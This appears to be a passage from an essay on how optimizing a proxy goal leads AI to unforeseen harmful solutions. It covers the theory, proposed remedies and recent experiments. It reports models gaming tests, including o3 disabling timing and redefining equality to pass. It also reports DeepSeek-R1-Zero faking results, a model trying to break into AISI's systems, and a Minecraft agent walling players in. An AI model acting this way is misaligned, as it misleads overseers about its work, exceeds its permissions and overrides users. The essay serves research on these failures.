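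"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the goal leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, and get a higher score, so it wouldn't have finished optimizing.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, for a total of 16. The designers tell it to maximize revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As it shifts resources,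 it may pass through a state in which all four are at 5, which gives the best possible total, 20. But it keeps going until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1. If the other two can fall no lower than zero, the total is then about 14.1, which is worse than at the start. Someone who watched only the first half would think the goal was a good one.

The proof assumes that lowering any omitted attribute frees something the AI can use. This is plausible for an AI that could use any matter or energy for its goal. It is less plausible for a weak system, which may have no way to turn the things we value into a higher score.

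Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the loss can be as large as you like if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, criticizes both conditions. In one of its examples, we value happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and an AI maximizes happiness alone. We end up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if we started with 3 of each but a small gain if we started with 2 of each. The first condition also excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although optimization can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

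Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Then an AI that optimizes far enough will leave us worse off. I find it hard to imagine that human freedom, for example, would not meet this condition. But the result concerns only the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm would begin.

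### Possible remedies

Yudkowsky would rather have an AI choose from kinds of plan that people have approved than from everything they haven't yet forbidden. The programmers in the heroin story would then have approved jokes and garbage collection, and a new drug would have been off limits even if nobody had thought of it. He would also give the AI a task of limited scope, which he says on Arbital may reduce unforeseen maxima but would not eliminate them by itself. People also have to draw the boundary of each approved category, and they can get it wrong.

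Another approach is to optimize less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a design for this, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks a range of ordinary actions by their expected score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. With that cutoff, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original range, so a disastrous action that was very rare there remains rare.

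How much this helps depends on the errors in the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), when very large errors become common enough relative to variation in what we really want, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent under the right amount of optimization pressure can do better than one with no information about its goal, but that amount may be hard to determine. Yudkowsky admits that a plan that scores well enough may still be bad for us. He also sees no clear way to make "don't try so hard" apply to every part of an agent and to any other agents it builds. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* criticizes quantilizers for still relying on a utility function and explores designs without one.

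A low-impact AI would avoid large effects on anything we might consider important, including things left out of its goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if an AI holds every omitted attribute constant, any rise in its score is a real improvement. But it is hard to protect many things that nobody has listed. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that no known formula captured the intuitive meaning of "low impact", and that some options we would reject don't have a large impact.

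People could also keep changing the AI's goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if the AI wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from intervening. People must also know which attributes matter most at each moment. Neth points out that if we could measure that, we would hardly need a simplified goal. He suggests stopping whenever things get worse, which only requires us to notice the decline, although harm can be delayed or have other causes.

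The most ambitious remedy is to give the AI a goal that covers everything we value, so that no variable we care about is left free. Yudkowsky thinks this would be very hard because what we value is so complex. Even a complete list might not be enough, because the AI also has to know how much each item matters. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant AI that cares about the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. If the balance between the two is wrong, its best option can be to buy the cheapest ingredients and give up on satisfaction completely. They prove only that goals with this flaw exist, and how likely training is to produce one is an open question.

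## Objections, and what AI systems have done

### Nobody will build that kind of AI

A natural objection to the heroin story is that nobody sensible would build an AI that way. One reader raises it in a comment on Arbital's page about nearest unblocked strategies. The reader is almost certainly Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback. In his reply, Yudkowsky addresses "Paul" and brings up approval agents, a design Christiano proposed.

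Christiano agrees that an AI built to maximize X, with a penalty for some of the bad ways of getting X, looks "totally doomed", so he doubts that anyone will build one. He argues that if we can't define what we value, we need a system that doesn't maximize something we have defined. The problem is then an argument against one approach to AI, and he expects reasonable people to be working on others.

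When an AI researcher hears about a weird alternative and says it isn't a problem, Yudkowsky suspects a failure of imagination. Christiano suggests that the researcher may instead believe that advanced AI won't pursue explicit goals, in which case they haven't missed anything. He accepts that both happen, and thinks he and Yudkowsky may disagree only about how often each does.

Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will search a rich set of options for the best one by some measure. He thought they would, and bet that approval agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly, would too once somebody worked out the design in more detail. An approval agent isn't given a goal like "produce smiles", but if it searches widely enough for a high rating, it may find an action that gets one by misleading the overseer.

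Current practice partly supports each of them. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, and on programming tasks the score often depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. According to *Maco-RL* (2026), models looked up the official fix in a project's version history or copied working code from another folder during such training. The developers then deleted the history and the copies. Scoring by an explicit test and removing the bad ways of passing it is close to the approach Christiano called doomed. However, the developers were patching the training tasks, and the trained model doesn't necessarily maximize anything.

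### The AI will know what we meant

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that these disasters require an AI too crude to be called superintelligent. When you look at a scene, thousands of small clues constrain how you interpret it, and you quickly settle on an interpretation that satisfies nearly all of them. Loosemore thinks a capable AI would judge its plans the same way, using everything it knows about people. To drug everyone, it would have to get thousands of these constraints wrong at once, independently.

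One critic answered that people disagree about what is good, so the constraints may never settle on a single plan. That is a fair objection for controversial plans but a weak one for molecular smiley faces, which hardly anyone wants. A better answer is that an AI may have all this knowledge and not use it to choose plans. We understand that evolution favoured the desire for sex because it leads to children, and we use contraception anyway. Loosemore may well be right if the same part of an AI understands people and chooses plans, but the understanding may make no difference if a separate part picks the highest-scoring plan.

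In 2023, Matthew Barnett made the objection more concrete by pointing to GPT-4. He argued that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and could give its judgments in writing. He recalled that people at MIRI had expected this to be hard, partly because of edge instantiation, and concluded that they should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before. He claimed only that we could ask GPT-4 about good outcomes, not that it cared about them.

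Barnett is right about the easy cases. If you ask a current language model whether someone who wanted more smiles would be happy with a galaxy of molecular smiley faces, it will answer no, as Hibbard in 2006 expected an intelligent machine would. But a judge has a harder time staying reliable when a powerful search is looking for anything the judge will approve of. One commenter imagined a smarter AI optimizing for a language model's approval and joked that it would convert the Earth into a nonsense string known to make some language models malfunction. Barnett responded to worries about strange futures by arguing that common-sense morality forbids doing anything crazy and irreversible, so an AI that followed it would first work out with us what we wanted.

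Experiments have since shown that a model can recognize a bad option and still choose it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes its tests of OpenAI's model o3. In one test, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and disabled part of the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly. After o3 had produced one plan of this kind, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. By contrast, the AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a common example in older collections of surprising AI solutions, had no concept of how people meant the game to be played.

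o3 may have treated the tests as puzzles where unconventional solutions were welcome. On some tasks it reliably maintained that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR therefore added instructions to one task, such as not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the task was supposed to help scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR admits the scenario was somewhat contrived.

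The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more mixed results in cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time when asked, and some may have misunderstood the rules. Others considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Better understanding might prevent the first kind of case but not the second.

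### Language models prefer normal options

A language model first learns to predict human text, so the ideas it produces tend to be ones that a person might have. One forum commenter argues that this lean towards normality makes language models behave a bit like quantilizers, which is why they don't currently cause edge instantiation. The commenter isn't sure this would last if a model became creative enough to find truly unusual plans.

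Another commenter thought it had already failed in the building game Minecraft. When a player asked a Claude model to collect wood, it took the wood from somebody's house. When a player asked for protection, it kept teleporting to them and building walls around them whenever monsters were near, which kept them safe but unable to play. The first commenter thought the model might have taken the wood because it didn't perceive the game well enough. These are anecdotes, but the walls are a good small example of pursuing safety without regard for anything else.

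Training for high scores may make a model less inclined to do the normal thing. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, using eight settings. In one setting, the AI recorded sales on the last day of the quarter and could reach its quota only by recording an invalid one. In another, it had to send customers a link for rating its service, and could raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers.

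In all four pairs, the model with the extra training exploited its task more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code. But some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater competence.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. All of their later training differed, so Thaman doesn't attribute the gap to reinforcement learning alone.

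Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to high rates of shortcut-taking, either. Thaman tested 13 models, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. Thaman then made the honest work two to ten times as demanding and left the shortcuts unchanged. The rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 1.8% for Sonnet and 1.2% for Opus. A preference for normal options may therefore weaken when the normal option becomes difficult, which is also when people most want a very capable AI.

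### Nobody can test the warning

It can seem as if no response from a critic would count against Yudkowsky's warning. He predicts that critics will fail to think of a weird alternative, and he also explains why they might be unconvinced when someone describes one.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They object that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems that exist before superintelligence, and that the theory's supporters say every new finding was compatible with it all along. The book's supporting material cites cases of AI blackmail and cheating as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are distinctly human. They also point out that developers have made language models much more controllable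 by releasing them, then noticing and patching problems.

One reader responded that some dangerous behaviour should not appear until AI is very capable, so the case for expecting it has to rest on logic. That is reasonable, but a sceptic still needs a way to tell good logical arguments from bad ones.

The warning about weird alternatives is easier to check than the book's thesis. It depends first on whether some option scores higher on a particular goal, and you can often work that out without considering anyone's psychology. Psychologists could also test directly whether people fail to foresee such options. And if the nearest unblocked strategy is a real problem, forbidding one exploit should often lead to a similar one.

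The objection is strongest when a search finds no weird alternative. Someone who expects one can always say that nobody has looked hard enough, and if the goal is complicated enough, there may be no way to prove them wrong.

### Cheats that designers missed

Whether an example of reward hacking supports Yudkowsky's warning depends partly on who designed the test and why. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately gave models opportunities to cheat, so their results can't show that designers overlook things. METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents in advance, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating, but o3 still cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of software tasks and in every run of one AI research task.

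In one quite strange case, o3 redefined what it means for two values to be equal, so that the scoring program would judge any answer correct. The "solution" took about zero milliseconds. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for a high score, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

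Most of the exploits were more ordinary. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with plausible made-up results, as a lazy contractor might. AISI found that models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the intended target, or probed the testing software for the answer. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least sometimes.

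A configuration mistake made one AISI task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI plainly hadn't planned for this, though a determined human hacker might have tried something similar.

These cases partly support Barnett and colleagues, since the behaviour looks more human than alien. They also suggest that people overlook ordinary options as well as weird ones. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had a separate AI agent look for weaknesses in their training tasks. It found many exploits that they had not seen during training and that their existing precautions did not cover, in a field where copying somebody else's solution is about the most obvious way to cheat. Asking an AI to find the options people missed is therefore a practical way to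 compensate for the failure Yudkowsky describes, as long as that AI is willing and able to report them.

The harm was small compared with Yudkowsky's examples. METR called the cheating it had seen in 2025 relatively benign, because it was usually easy to spot. But cheating can badly distort what people believe about a model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

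### Forbidding one exploit

Patching can work well when the task is fairly contained. Thaman reduced the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% by protecting the scoring files, restricting what models could read and adding stricter checks, without a significant loss of honest successes. The most effective single measure, protecting the scoring process, cut the rate by only about 42%.

That fits the finding in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) that many vulnerable tasks allow several distinct exploits. The MiMo developers repeatedly repaired their tasks and reran the hacking agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them. A more capable agent might find others, but the process did end.

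*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 72 systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with the later corrections removed. A language model proposed strategies, another model simulated the results, and reinforcement learning strengthened the proposals that scored well. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. After each round, the researchers turned the successful loopholes into new prohibitions, which the model then had to obey.

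The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real authorities had later closed. The researchers ran five of the simulations for 100 rounds. The highest scores came early, but the model kept finding more loopholes, and its later proposals often kept the same basic trick while sounding more compliant. Raising the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20-fold delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. This resembles the pattern in the heroin story, although here the prohibitions often addressed the visible form of a loophole and not its cause, so better ones might have worked for longer.

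The effect of training is less clear. The same model found 54% of the real loopholes without further training when the researchers sampled the same number of proposals from it. On the fictional rule systems, the model did better without the training than with it. The real loopholes had also appeared in news reports and policy documents, so some of them may have been in the model's original training data.

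In one simulation, the model earned a point for every dollar a traveller saved on a flight and 50 points for a successful arrival. It recommended "hidden-city" tickets, among other tricks. If a flight to Chicago with a stop in Detroit costs less than a flight to Detroit, a traveller going to Detroit books the Chicago flight and gets off at the stop. The model also advised taking only hand luggage, because a checked bag would go on to Chicago, and keeping the traveller's frequent-flyer account off the booking. Airlines forbid hidden-city ticketing, but some travellers do it anyway. Whether it is a bad result depends on whose values V represents, since the passenger saves money at the airline's expense.

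An unforeseen option can be useful even to the people who wrote the rules. In a simulation of American drug-patent law, a model found loopholes, and the prohibitions that followed matched, in order, a restriction Congress passed in 2003, one from a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and reforms that legislators had proposed but not enacted. Liu and colleagues suggest running this kind of search on a new rule before it takes effect and having experts check the results.
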